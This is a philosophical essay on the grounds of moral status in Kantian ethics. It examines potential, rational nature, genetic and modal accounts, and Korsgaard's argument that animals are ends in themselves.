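In other cases, some of these claims are true and others are false. An adult with a profound cognitive impairment from conception never had the potential to reason, but she is human. An infant with anencephaly is also human, but will never be conscious. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan imagines a Superchimp, a chimpanzee that scientists engineer to have the mental capacities of a normal ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage reduces its capacities to those of an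 ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. McMahan uses the case to test theories of misfortune, but it is just as useful for testing theories of status.

### What a being will become

The potential claim rests on a real difference between a newborn and a puppy. Neither can weigh reasons now, and the puppy is in some ways more capable. But in a few years the newborn will be asking whether it was fair to take her brother's toy, which the puppy will never do.

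The usual objection is that someone who will hold a right does not hold it yet. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that Jimmy Carter was a potential president at six, but this gave him no claim to command the army. Similarly, if only rational beings have a right not to be used merely as means, a newborn, who is only potentially rational, seems not to have that right yet.

The comparison is less convincing when a right protects someone's chance of developing an ability. Suppose a surgeon removes the part of a newborn's brain that she would need in order to reason, and she lives on as a contented, permanent infant. He has done her a terrible wrong, although she never could reason and now never will. Her potential must be part of the explanation, but it may matter only because it gave her a great deal to lose, so the case does not show that she had full status before the operation. That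 reading would also fit Dean's view that potential mainly gives us a reason to develop it.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, shows that giving this kind of weight to a being's future has implications for abortion. Many people think that if doctors could enhance a fetus that would otherwise grow up profoundly impaired, there would be a moral reason to do so for the fetus's own sake. If the strength of that reason depends on how much better the enhanced life would be, a healthy fetus that is already conscious must have an even stronger interest in not being aborted. It would lose its whole life, whereas the impaired fetus would still have a life without the enhancement.

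Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion seems to let someone accept both the potential claim and abortion, because she argues that a woman may refuse to let a fetus use her body even if it has the same status as an adult. McMahan replies that her argument would also allow the woman to injure the fetus and leave it with lifelong pain, provided that this served her purpose equally well and was better for the fetus than death. He finds this unacceptable. A defender of the potential claim must therefore answer McMahan or oppose many late abortions, though opponents of abortion will not see the latter as a problem.

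The potential claim could also include dogs. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* describes a dog that becomes a person over several years after scientists insert genes that make new brain tissue grow. If such a treatment existed, every dog might be a potential person. One could answer that a newborn's potential is intrinsic, whereas the dog's comes from outside. McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree, and babies do need years of outside help to learn to talk. Still, teaching a baby to use the brain she is growing is very different from giving a dog a different brain. But requiring intrinsic potential would exclude an infant who needs gene therapy to develop normally, and it would be odd if she acquired full status only when the therapy began.

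Even if these problems were solved, the claim that potential grounds standing would not cover the adult with an impairment from conception, the infant with anencephaly or the Superchimp after its injury.

### Kain's reading of Kant

Kant describes children as persons who already have freedom, not as potential persons who will acquire it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:280–281), he argues that parents have brought a person into the world without her consent, and therefore must make her content with her condition as far as they can. They may not destroy her as if she were their property or something they had made, because nobody can make "a being endowed with freedom" the way one makes an object.

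Patrick Kain explains this passage through Kant's biology and psychology and his views about the origin of freedom. Kant thought that living things inherit predispositions, which they can develop but cannot add to. He also thought that we cannot understand how a physical process could produce a free being. If a grown woman is free, then, she must have had the predisposition to freedom from the beginning, rather than becoming free when her brain reached a certain size. Every other child of human parents must have it too, whether or not the predisposition ever develops. On this reading, a newborn whose reason is undeveloped is an actual person, and so is an adult with a profound impairment.

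This reading makes good sense of Kant's claim that the predispositions belong to the possibility of human nature. It is harder to reconcile with another passage in the same book (6:336), where he compares a child born outside marriage to contraband and says that the state can ignore its destruction. But Kant bases this on the child's legal position and does not say there that the child lacks freedom.

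The greater difficulty is whether anyone should still accept the argument. We cannot understand how freedom arises, but that is no evidence that it was there at conception. The Superchimp would also be a counterexample to Kant's biology, because scientists would have given it a capacity its parents lacked. A modern Kantian who agrees with Kant about newborns needs a replacement for Kant's predispositions, and the two obvious candidates are belonging to a rational kind and having the right genes.

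### Belonging to a rational kind

Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, observe that people who believe in a special human dignity almost always think all humans have it equally. They think only the kind claim can explain this. If dignity depended on developed abilities, people with greater abilities would have more of it, but nobody is more of a human being than anyone else. The kind claim would answer Arneson's challenge about where to draw the line. It would also protect us from a superior reasoner, because such a being could have a rational nature but not more of one than we do.

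Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, describes a rational nature as one oriented to conceptual thought and deliberate choice. He distinguishes it from an accidental attribute, which a thing can lack and still be what it is. It may be hours before a woman under general anaesthetic can deliberate. A newborn will take years, and someone with a profound impairment will never be able to. On Lee's view, all three have the same rational nature, though they face different obstacles to exercising it.

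McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument and rejects it. Biologists classify us as human by such things as ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, so reason is typical of humans but not essential to being one. McMahan denies that what is typical of a kind automatically belongs to the nature of each member. For example, most people are right-handed, but left-handed people are not right-handed by nature. Lee could reply that reason is much more central to how humans live than right-handedness is. That is true of most of us but seems false of someone who has never been able to reason.

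McMahan also asks what happens when a kind has a bad feature. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, and everyone deserves hell unless Jesus saves them. God creates one woman without original sin, but she has never heard of Jesus. If we should treat individuals according to the nature of their kind, God should send her to hell. But surely a just God would consider whether she herself was sinful. The kind claim appeals to us partly because we normally use it to raise someone's status, and its defenders have not explained why it should not also lower someone's status.

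The Superchimp creates a similar problem. Before its injury, it can reason as well as a ten-year-old, although its kind cannot. A defender can say that having reason oneself is also enough for full status. But then the Superchimp loses that status when it is injured, whereas a human with the same injury and remaining abilities keeps hers.

In McMahan's sequel to the case, the enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. If a kind is rational when its typical members are, the ordinary chimpanzees would gain full status without changing. Calling the enhanced animals a new species might avoid this, but McMahan points out that an equally large inherited loss of capacity should then also create a new species, which would put some impaired humans outside ours.

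Lloyd imagines that someone splits humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, by changing only who can have children with whom. By coincidence, all the A-humans in the next generation have a severe inherited impairment, but only a few of the B-humans do. The kind claim seems to give the impaired B-humans a higher status than equally impaired A-humans, which is very hard to believe.

These two cases count against versions of the kind claim that rely on what is normal for a species, such as Scanlon's view that we can wrong beings "of a kind that is normally capable" of responding to reasons. Lee could say that a nature is not a statistical average, so it doesn't matter how many others have the same impairment. But he would have to explain how we know that an adult impaired from conception has a rational nature. We cannot tell from anything she has done, and if we infer it from what other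 humans can do, we are relying on the average again.

### Whether the kind claim is speciesist

Speciesism, a term modelled on "racism", is the unjustified favouring of one species over others. McMahan compares belonging to the same species with belonging to the same race. Both are biological relations, and neither is close or personal, unlike the relation between parent and child. He doubts that either could matter in itself.

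This is a good objection to the view that humans should be loyal to one another. The kind claim is different, as McMahan recognises, because it does not favour our own kind over other rational kinds. If Martians were moral agents, the kind claim would require them to respect a profoundly impaired human as much as any other. Loyalty among humans would give them only an indirect reason, like the one they would have for treating our pets well. If the kind claim is true, it is therefore much more useful than species loyalty for protection against a superior non-human reasoner.

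On the kind claim, an individual has her status because of what others of her kind can do. This needs justification as much as a prejudice in favour of humans would, though it is not such a prejudice.

### The genetic basis of moral agency

Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, tries to include all humans without speciesism by basing rights on a physical feature of each individual. He proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency. A non-human could have this basis too, so rights do not depend on species. Having the genetic basis also differs from having the potential for moral agency, because someone can have the right genes and still have no prospect of reasoning. For instance, a lack of oxygen at birth can destroy the brain tissue an infant needs for reasoning without changing her genes.

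The genetic claim gives a plausible result for the Superchimp. Its engineered genes survive its injury, so the claim treats it the same way as a human with the same damage. The claim also covers an infant with anencephaly, unless a fault in the relevant genes caused the condition.

Grau, in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, argues that the account does both too much and too little. Liao replied in a later paper, Liao (2012), *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, which lists three objections from Grau and rejects them all:

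- The account does not include every human being.
- It includes things that do not seem to deserve rights.
- It treats the genetic basis as valuable in itself, when it is valuable only as a means.

If an adult's impairment comes from a fault in the genes that would have built a reasoning brain, it is doubtful that she has the genetic basis for rationality at all. Yet a newly fertilised egg may have it in full.

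The objection about value seems the most serious, especially for a Kantian. Genes for moral agency matter because they can produce that agency, and this reason for valuing them is missing if they never will. Garthoff makes a similar point about preconditions of reason with the example of a bridge that no road connects to the network. Even if the capacity for morality has dignity, its biological cause does not necessarily have dignity when the capacity is missing.

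### The subject of a whole life

In a 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard eventually defended her view that infants and people with severe impairments are rational beings. According to Korsgaard (2022), *Précis of fellow creatures*, the argument from marginal cases is mistaken about what sort of thing has moral standing. Infancy is a stage of life, so an infant is not a special kind of being. Standing belongs to the "atemporal subject of a life", meaning whoever lives the life, considered apart from any particular time in it.

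We already think about people in this way. If a doctor carelessly injures a newborn girl, she can tell him twenty years later, "You injured me," rather than "You injured a baby who later turned into me." This also answers Feinberg. Carter had the powers of a president for four years, but he was the same person at six as he was in office. If moral status belongs to the person rather than to a period of his life, he already has it as a child.

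The whole-life claim works well for someone with dementia, who has reasoned for most of her life. It also covers the Superchimp after its injury. But some newborns die within a week without ever reasoning. If their status depended on reasoning at some point in their lives, killing a newborn would ensure that she had never had full status, which cannot be right.

Korsgaard therefore needs a further argument, about how living things work. She says that a living being is a functional unity, not a collection of properties. A dog makes its choices without reason and gets on well. Someone whose reason is damaged does not become like a dog, just as a car that loses its engine is broken and does not become a bicycle, which works without one. Korsgaard says that such a "defective being" should function rationally but cannot, and that we should not confuse it with a different kind of being. On this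 view, the newborn who dies was a rational being from the start, because she was developing into one who would live by reason. Korsgaard does not conclude that we should treat infants and impaired adults exactly as we treat other adults, since we also have to respond to their actual condition.

This version of the kind claim is more convincing because it appeals to how an individual's own parts work together, not to an average. It suits people who have lost their reason through injury or illness, and many people with lifelong impairments who have some ability to reason but have trouble using it. The difficult case is again the adult impaired from conception. If her genes never provided for a brain that could reason, it is unclear whether her reason is broken or absent. McMahan argues that when an individual's nature differs greatly from what is typical of its kind, its own nature determines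 what is good for it. If he is right, we cannot assume that this adult should function rationally just because her parents do.

Even if we grant that she is a defective rational being, this explains only why she is not like a dog. We still need a reason to give her the same status as someone whose reason works. Belonging to a kind does not give an individual the abilities typical of that kind, just as a car without an engine is still a car but cannot be driven.

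Infants with anencephaly raise a separate problem because they will never be conscious. Korsgaard thinks only beings with conscious selves have a good of their own in the relevant sense, so such an infant may not be the subject of a life. McMahan would welcome this result, but Lee and George would not.

### What one could have been

Kagan proposes modal personism as another way to give a profoundly impaired adult a higher status than a dog. A modal person is someone who is not a person but could have been one. Kagan uses "person" to mean someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. For example, a man whose brain was damaged by an accident in the womb would otherwise have grown up to be a person. As McMahan describes the view, this possibility gives the man a somewhat higher status than an animal with the same mental capacities. Kagan thinks the view explains what is special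 about being human, since members of a species whose typical members are persons could normally have been persons themselves.

In his later book, Kagan says that being a modal person comes in degrees. According to Lloyd, the degree depends on how different the world would have to be for the individual to be a person. If a man suffered brain damage in a car accident, the world would only have to be slightly different. A dog could become a person only if scientists had invented a suitable treatment, so it is a very weak modal person. This view gives a good result for the two species, because the impaired A-humans could easily have escaped their unlikely mutations and so have the same status as equally impaired B-humans.

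One objection is that some impaired people could not have been persons. If someone's impairment comes from her genes, perhaps a child with different genes would have been somebody else. Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would make this difference. But his intuition is that if she really could not have been otherwise, her status would be no higher than that of an animal with similar capacities. McMahan thinks that most people who are severely impaired from the start could not have been persons. He believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human body. On this view, the individual who now exists usually never had a chance to be a person, because the brain lost the physical basis for personhood before it became conscious. An infant with anencephaly never has a mind, so on McMahan's view it could not have been a person either, though Kagan thinks it could have been.

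Kagan's original definition also creates a problem about newborns, because it covers only those who have lost the chance to become persons. On its own, it would give an infant with anencephaly a status-raising feature that a healthy newborn lacks, which McMahan finds impossible to accept. Kagan considers adding potential persons, and his later book gives potential capacities a role of their own. But if being closer to personhood raises one's status, a fetus late in pregnancy may count for more than an adult with a similar mind who will never be a person, which most people would also find hard to accept.

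Lloyd asks why it should matter what someone could have been. He thinks the most promising answer is that people should not lose their status through bad luck. He tests this by comparing two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other child's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but this gives her no stronger claim to help. Likewise, it may be especially sad that an impaired man came so close to being a person, but it is hard to see why this should make him count for more.

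Lloyd adds that the appeal to luck is one-sided. Suppose a genetic fluke gives a dog called Romulus the mind of a typical human. Kagan rightly says that his status should rise to match. But if bad luck cannot greatly lower someone's status, we need to know why good luck can greatly raise it.

In discussing misfortune, McMahan compares two infants in hospital who will never develop any further. One has suffered brain damage, and the other has been impaired from conception. He thinks the one with brain damage is more unfortunate, because she has lost a potential that the other never had. He may be right, but we would not expect the nurses to show her more respect.

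### Which beings each claim covers

The table applies the claims to the four cases. It splits Korsgaard's view in two because reasoning at some stage of life and being a creature that should function by reason are separate grounds of standing.

| Ground of status | Newborn | Adult impaired from conception | Infant with anencephaly | Superchimp after its injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will become rational | Yes | No | No | No |
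| Belongs to a rational kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the genetic basis | Yes | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Yes |
| Reasons at some stage of life | Only if she lives long enough | No | No | Yes |
| Should function by reason | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful | Probably |
| Could have been a person | If potential persons count | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

A Kantian has good ways to explain why newborns have full status. The most plausible is probably to combine potential with the whole-life claim, so that a newborn has full status because she is already the individual who will live a rational life if nobody prevents it. This argument may well extend to late fetuses, and the Kantian would have to accept that or explain how they differ from newborns.

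Only the kind claim clearly covers every human. But it implies that two beings with the same mental capacities, history and prospects could differ greatly in status because of what others of their kind can do. It also gives full status to an infant who will never have any experiences. Lee and George may accept that result, but not many Kantians would seek it out.

None of these grounds is convincing for an adult who has been impaired from conception. The appeal to species nature includes her but doesn't explain why other people's abilities should matter so much, and the other grounds either exclude her or depend on disputed claims about genes and identity. If she nevertheless has full status, as most of us believe, it probably rests on something other than rational nature. She can be comfortable or in pain, and her life can go well or badly for her. These facts concern her directly and don't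 depend on what she might have been, but they are also true of a dog.

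## Korsgaard's argument that animals are ends in themselves

Korsgaard thinks any being whose life can go well or badly for it is an end in itself. This includes both a dog and an adult impaired from conception. Regan and the utilitarians also give animals standing on roughly this basis, but they do not derive it from Kant. Korsgaard argues that Kant's own argument for the Formula of Humanity commits us to treating animals as ends in themselves, although he did not see this. She made the case in her 2004 lecture, refined it in 2012 and expanded it in chapter 8 of her 2018 book. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, calls hers the most highly developed Kantian account of duties towards animals.

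The argument has six steps:

1. When we decide to pursue something, we take it to be good absolutely, meaning that everyone has some reason to value our getting it.
2. Most of the things we pursue are not good in themselves. Before we choose them, they are only good for us.
3. So in choosing them we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and thereby claim to be ends in ourselves.
4. The basis of this claim is that things can be good or bad for us, not that we can make moral laws.
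5. Things can also be good or bad for other animals.
6. So we must treat what is good for them as good absolutely too, and regard them as ends in themselves.

On Korsgaard's reading, Kant accepts the first three steps. The fourth is her own, and she needs it to reach animals.

### How things can be good for an animal

Rust is bad for a car in that it stops the car from running well, but since people make cars for their own purposes, it is really bad for the owner. A drought is bad for a plant in a deeper sense, because a plant functions to keep itself alive and reproduce, whatever use anyone has for it. An animal can also feel how it is doing and act accordingly. A thirsty dog finds its thirst unpleasant, looks for water and enjoys drinking it. Korsgaard says that such a being "matters to itself".

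An animal can matter to itself, in Korsgaard's sense, without being selfish. A bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks is also pursuing its own ends. Nor does an animal have to like everything that is good for it. No dog enjoys an injection, but it can enjoy being healthy afterwards. An animal doesn't need a sophisticated idea of itself either. A dog that comes when someone calls its name, or notices that another dog is growling at it, has some sense of self.

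In the 2022 précis of her book, Korsgaard defines a thing's functional good as whatever helps it function well, so even a car has one. A final good is an end of action, and only beings with conscious selves have one. She identifies an animal's good with functioning well, whereas utilitarians usually identify it with pleasure. She treats pleasure as partly a way of perceiving that things are going well. Since an animal's functioning is more or less the same thing as its life, she concludes that life itself is good for it. This helps explain why she objects even to killing animals painlessly.

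In 2004, Korsgaard was tempted to extend her argument beyond animals to plants and machines. A drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and people wince when someone breaks a fine tool. She did not insist that we have duties to plants or machines, but she refused to treat the idea as absurd. In her later book, she limits the argument to sentient beings, which fits it better because we claim more for ourselves than properly working bodies. Few of us would think it good for us to spend forty years in perfect physical health but permanently unconscious.

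### What we claim when we choose

Korsgaard works from the Formula of Humanity because Kant's other well-known test, the Formula of Universal Law, is little help with animals. That test is whether everyone could act on the same principle. A false promise fails it, because if everyone in need of money made false promises, no lender would believe them. But killing an animal for food works just as well however many people do it. Korsgaard imagines a researcher who lures his former pet to the laboratory table by calling "kitty" and promising a treat. Cats would still fall for this if everyone did it. Killing people also works however many people do it, so she concludes that the test is inadequate, not that such acts are permissible.

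The argument from the Formula of Humanity starts with ordinary choices. Korsgaard's example in the 2012 paper is Anna, who decides to grow vegetables. On Kant's view, a vegetable garden has no value independent of anyone's interests. Anna wants one, and it would be good for her, but she does not think of it as merely good for her. She thinks she has a good reason to dig, and she expects her neighbours not to trample the beds unless they have a good reason of their own. According to Korsgaard, it is as if Anna said that what is important to her is important absolutely, because she is important.

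Korsgaard rejects the simpler explanation that rational beings have a special intrinsic value which makes their choices worth respecting. She does so partly because Kant denies that we have the insight into reality needed to detect such a value. Such a value also would not explain why we should respect anyone's *choices*, since a nation might treasure and guard its prince without ever letting him decide anything.

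Korsgaard next asks what about Anna supports her claim to be important. Kant's answer is her autonomy as a lawmaker. Korsgaard agrees that choosing involves a kind of lawmaking. Once Anna has chosen to have a garden, she has to weed it even when she doesn't feel like it, though she may skip a day to visit a sick friend. When she weeds on a cold morning, she respects her autonomy by treating her earlier choice as a law.

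But Anna could not respect that choice before she had made it. While she was deciding, her only reason to think the garden was worth having was that it would be good for her. Korsgaard infers that Anna was claiming importance as a being for whom things can be good or bad. Korsgaard adds that food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for us as animals, not as lawmakers.

In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Kahn finds two versions of this step. The weaker one starts from interests. If my interest in not suffering matters, so does a hen's. The stronger one, which Kahn thinks Korsgaard prefers, starts from the self that has the interests. If I matter because things can be good or bad for me, the hen matters for the same reason. The difference is important for interests we do not share. Hens like to bathe in dust and people generally do not, so only the stronger version clearly gives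 us a reason to let them.

### Two ways of being an end in itself

Korsgaard thinks that Kant conflated two senses of being an end in itself. A being is an end in itself in the active sense if it can make laws for others and so oblige them to respect its choices. It is one in the passive sense if others must treat what is good for it as good absolutely. The two senses differ because a law can protect someone who had no part in making it. In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard imagines a country where only men can vote, and they pass a law that guarantees free speech to everyone. A woman there cannot make the laws, but if a man tries to silence her, she has a claim against him under a law that he accepts.

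Unlike the woman, a dog cannot appeal to a law, but the law can still be about what is good for the dog. This shows a gap in Kant's reasoning. He argues that we have no duties to animals because they cannot make moral laws, but that follows only if the laws we make cannot protect anyone except other lawmakers.

The two senses call for different kinds of protection. If an ordinary adult refuses an operation, her surgeon should normally accept this, even if the operation would save her life. If a dog struggles on the vet's table, its owner may hold it still, because he has to respect the dog's good, which the operation serves. The prohibition on using someone as a mere means changes too. Korsgaard explains it for people in terms of consent, which a dog cannot give. For a dog, we have to ask whether the use is compatible with its good. Using a sheepdog for herding might pass this test if its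 owner treats it well, but keeping a hen in a tiny cage does not.

A newborn, a dog and an adult impaired from conception all have a good of their own, so they all have passive standing, whatever their potential or species. A superior reasoner that felt nothing might be able to make moral laws, but it is unclear whether anything would be good or bad for it in Korsgaard's sense.

The passive sense does not explain why the impaired adult should have a higher status than the dog. Korsgaard can appeal to her separate view that such an adult is a rational being whose reason does not work, but that view needs its own defense.

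### Whether my good gives others a reason

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, agrees that we should treat animals much better, especially in farming and experiments, but rejects Korsgaard's argument for it. He objects to its first step. When I choose something for a good reason, I may well think others could see the sense in it. But they might see only that it makes sense for anyone in my situation. It does not follow that they have any reason to value my success.

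For example, a man running for the last bus can expect bystanders to understand why he is running, since they would run too in his place. It is a further claim that they have a reason to care whether he catches it. Godfrey-Smith compares this with belief. If you saw the suspect's car outside the house and I did not, I can agree that your suspicion is reasonable without sharing it. He adds that two people eyeing each other's poorly guarded belongings can each see that the other's plan makes sense without having any concern for the other.

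Korsgaard appeals to the fact that we expect others not to interfere with us without a good reason. Godfrey-Smith says he hopes that others will leave him alone and is glad when they do, but does not assume that they have reason to help him. Kahn defends Korsgaard against him in three ways:

- Even if this argument for the first step fails, the step may still be true.
- We expect others not to interfere only if other things are equal, so it is no counterexample that they sometimes have good reason to.
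- Godfrey-Smith may not have noticed what his own attitude to his ends implies, just as someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without seeing everything that follows from them.

These replies do little to support the first step. The first reply leaves Korsgaard needing another argument, and the third assumes the implication that Godfrey-Smith denies. His distinction between understanding someone's goal and having a reason to care about it seems right.

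But the objection applies to people as much as to animals. If the man's goals give bystanders no reason to care, then neither step 1 nor Kant's original argument can show that we should respect one another. Korsgaard says she is mainly addressing readers who already accept that rational beings have claims on one another. These readers cannot use Godfrey-Smith's objection to exclude only animals. They could still resist Korsgaard if they accept those claims on other grounds, for example because they think reason has a dignity of its own. The argument therefore works best against readers who accept Kant's conclusion about people for the reason Korsgaard finds in Kant.

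We can also doubt whether we always take our ends to be good. Someone can eat a whole packet of biscuits while thinking it a bad idea. Korsgaard would explain this as self-deception, but some people who do it seem to see their situation clearly. Perhaps she does not need the claim that we always take our ends to be good. Nearly all of us sometimes treat our own interests as reasons for other people to act, for instance when we ask a stranger to get off our foot, and we can then ask what entitles us to do so.

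### Whether value depends on beings who care

The second step depends on Korsgaard's view that nothing is good until it matters to someone. She holds that even if some values did not depend on us, we could not detect them, so we can start only from the fact that some things are good or bad for us. Kahn doubts that everyone has to reason this way. He imagines a twelfth-century Christian who believes that some ends are good in themselves. Given her beliefs, she may be quite rational in thinking that she pursues them because they are good, not because she is important.

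The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Korsgaard would do better without the controversial view that all value is a human creation. She argues that political principles should be acceptable to people with different religions and philosophies, and that we can believe in the worth of animals' lives without holding this view. Kahn replies that Korsgaard is defending a complete moral theory, not just political principles, and that her argument fails without the premise. He is right that the argument needs it, because if the garden were good in itself, Anna could choose it for that reason without claiming any importance for herself. But Nussbaum is right that someone can accept the conclusion about animals without the premise. If animals' lives have value in themselves, we have a reason to protect them whether or not our own choices presuppose that value.

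Korsgaard also changed this part of the argument over time. According to Kahn, her early work holds that nothing is objectively good independently of *rational* beings, and her later work replaces "rational" with "sentient". This is a substantial change, because if value begins with sentience rather than rational choice, the good of animals doesn't need someone to confer value on it. Things could already be good or bad for animals before any rational being existed. Even in 2018, though, she thinks that only rational beings can turn what is good or bad for animals into moral law.

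### Whether the claim is only about rational beings

The fourth step is crucial for animals. Suppose Anna says that her interests matter only because they are hers. In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard answers that Anna would then have no duties to other people either, since their interests aren't hers. Her view also gives nobody else a reason to care about her. And the scope of "mine" is unclear, because Anna would have to explain what makes tomorrow's interests hers. The first answer is enough to refute anyone who wants to keep duties to people but reject duties to animals.

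A more careful opponent would say that Anna's interests matter because they belong to a rational being, so her toothache and yours matter but a dog's does not. Kahn notes that several of Korsgaard's critics have suggested something like this. Korsgaard has two replies.

Her reply in the lecture is that people who say this are lying or deceiving themselves. She compares them to a white man who says that in valuing his own freedom he values only the freedom of white men. If a genetic test produced the startling result that he was a black woman, he would hardly conclude that his freedom did not matter. Similarly, imagine that you are about to lose your reason, and that you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Korsgaard doubts that you could sincerely say that it won't matter. (She credits this form of the test to Allan Gibbard, who took it from R. M. Hare.)

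Kahn thinks that many people could say it sincerely. He cites a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which someone tells you that he will wipe your brain clean and then torture you. When Kahn asks his students whether they should be afraid, only a handful say yes. He admits that losing one's memories differs from losing one's reason, but he thinks that losing one's reason would be an even deeper loss, and that people who do not worry about being tortured after the first loss therefore need not worry about being tortured after the second.

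This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students may think the victim will no longer be them. If so, they have no reason to be afraid for themselves, but they may still think the torture matters a great deal. I might not be afraid of what someone will do to a stranger, but that does not mean I think it is fine. A better test would be to ask the students whether they would press a button to prevent the torture if doing so had no downside for them. Presumably nearly all would.

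Kahn also points out that people care about what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves. In parts of Europe, authorities used to dismember the bodies of the worst criminals, partly because people believed this would keep the criminals from being resurrected. People cared about a body because of whose it was, and we may likewise care about our animal interests because they belong to us or to people like us. Kahn adds that most people seem untroubled by what happens to animals on factory farms and in laboratories.

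But corpses feel nothing, which is an obvious reason for their treatment to matter only because of who they were, whereas a dog's pain is bad for the dog. And people may be untroubled by factory farms because they try not to think about them. Kahn is right, though, that someone who sincerely values animal nature only in rational beings is not inconsistent merely because she is like a dog in other respects.

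In her 2012 paper, Korsgaard makes the more modest claim that the restriction to rational beings "is not driven by the argument". Only rational beings can claim that their interests matter, but the claim need not be only about rational beings. This is correct, and it removes one reason for excluding animals. It does not by itself give us a reason to include them, because nothing so far rules out the restriction.

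### Where the argument needs another premise

Korsgaard can argue that we want to avoid toothache because it hurts, which has nothing to do with our being lawmakers. Her critics can partly answer that food, rest and freedom from pain also help us to reason, so a rational being could value them for that purpose. But this poorly describes why most people value them. We want the dentist to use an anaesthetic even if the pain would be over in a minute and would not affect our thinking afterwards.

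But Korsgaard originally set out to show what *every* rational choice presupposes. Someone who ate only to keep a clear head, and did not mind pain for its own sake, would be strange, but she could still make rational choices without claiming any importance for her animal nature. If this is right, the argument applies only to beings that care about such things for their own sake. Almost every human being does, so this limit matters little to the question of how we should treat dogs.

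Kahn's last objection draws on Korsgaard's early argument that our ends get their value from rational choice. In his example, eating a piece of chocolate is good only if it contributes to someone's happiness, and that person's happiness is good only if they deserve it by having a good will, which is the power of rational choice exercised successfully. He infers that our animal interests also get their value from rational choice. If so, it is natural to think that animal interests matter only when they belong to rational beings, in which case Korsgaard's early argument undermines her later one.

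This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both the early account and the new argument as they stand. Korsgaard can reply by using her distinction between who makes a law and what the law is about. In the 2004 lecture, she says that if we lost our reason, "the content of the legislation would stand, even though its form would fall". Voters make a law against murder, but it also protects people who cannot vote. In the same way, rational choice could turn a being's interests into claims even if that being is not capable of rational choice.

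The reply shows that moral laws *can* protect animals. To show that they *must*, Korsgaard needs a premise about what makes an interest worth protecting. An opponent could say it is the ability to claim that one's interests are important, which people have and dogs lack. The argument from choice does not settle this, because a rational being who makes a claim can always both feel pain and demand that others take her pain into account.

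There are good reasons to side with Korsgaard, but they come from outside the argument. Someone who asks for help with a toothache gives the pain as her reason, not her ability to ask. If a stroke left her unable to make demands of anyone, we would still think her toothache mattered for its own sake. A newborn's pain also seems to matter in itself, although a newborn has never claimed anything. If we add the premise that an interest matters because of how things are for the being that has it, the argument covers dogs as well. But many people would accept the conclusion from this premise alone, without any argument about what our choices presuppose.

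### How much an animal's good counts

Korsgaard argues that value is always "tethered", meaning that whatever is good is good for someone and whatever is important is important to someone. A child's life is important to the child and her parents, and a dog's life is important to the dog. According to Korsgaard, there is no further point of view from which the child is more important, so it makes no sense to say that people matter more than animals. She thinks it also makes no sense to say that our lives are better because they include music and science. A dog cannot appreciate these things, so they are not good for the dog and it does not miss out by lacking them.

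In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard left more room for differences in status. She suggested that a deeper sense of self might support the common intuition that it is worse to mistreat higher animals than lower ones, and worst of all to mistreat people. That would be hard to reconcile with her later view that we cannot rank creatures by importance.

The later view does not show that people and dogs are equals either, because if we cannot compare their importance, we cannot say that they are equally important. Korsgaard's argument therefore gives animals moral standing but does not determine their status. Someone who can pull either a child or a dog from a river, but not both, learns from it only that each life is good absolutely. The distinction between the two senses of being an end does not imply that the child has a stronger claim, though a Kantian might say that she does because she is also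 an end in the active sense, or will be. The distinction implies that we should respect people's choices as well as their good, but not that their good counts for more.

Korsgaard also thinks that tethered value rules out adding up benefits to different creatures, because a total that no one enjoys is not good for anyone. A researcher then could not justify killing a monkey by adding together small benefits to a million patients, and animals would be close to inviolable. But tethered value probably does not imply this much. We can agree that every death is bad for the one who dies and still think that five deaths are worse than one, because something terrible has happened to five individuals. To protect the monkey, Korsgaard needs a separate argument that we may not sacrifice one being for others.

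Her practical conclusions are strict:

| Use of animals | Korsgaard's view |
|---|---|
| Eating them | Wrong, even if they come from farms that treat them well |
| Scientific experiments | Wrong |
| Work and pets | Acceptable only if compatible with their good, and if society does not leave them entirely at their owners' mercy |

Wild animals are harder to accommodate in Korsgaard's argument. If a zebra's life is good absolutely, it might seem that we should stop lions from eating zebras. Some utilitarians accept that we should end predation if we ever learn how. Korsgaard tentatively rejects this because ending predation would mean changing animals so much that we would be replacing them with others, which does the existing ones no good. She compares it to gentrification, in which a neighbourhood improves because its poorer residents have had to leave. This is a good objection to redesigning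 lions, but it is less clear that it applies to someone who could easily lift out a fawn stuck in a frozen pond.

Another worry is that nobody could live up to these standards. People kill spiders, farmers kill insects to grow vegetables, and cats eat meat. Many philosophers would say that we cannot have a duty to do the impossible, so there must be something wrong with the theory. In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard replies that moral standards come from us, and nothing guarantees that the world makes it possible to meet them. Our inability to avoid all harm to animals does not excuse the harm we can avoid. She thinks we certainly don't need to hunt, and that people in developed countries don't need to eat meat.

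## Whether protection depends on the ability to reciprocate

According to Korsgaard's argument, a dog does not have to keep a bargain, respect anyone or explain itself to count morally. Many philosophers think this ignores the mutual character of morality, in which I accept limits on how I treat you and you accept the same limits on how you treat me.

Reciprocity can mean two things here. In reciprocity of benefit, people accept limits because each gains. Two fishing villages might stop cutting each other's nets because both then catch more. In reciprocity of accountability, people accept limits because they can ask one another for reasons and answer for what they do. If a stranger steps on your foot, you can ask him to explain himself even if neither of you has anything to gain from the other.

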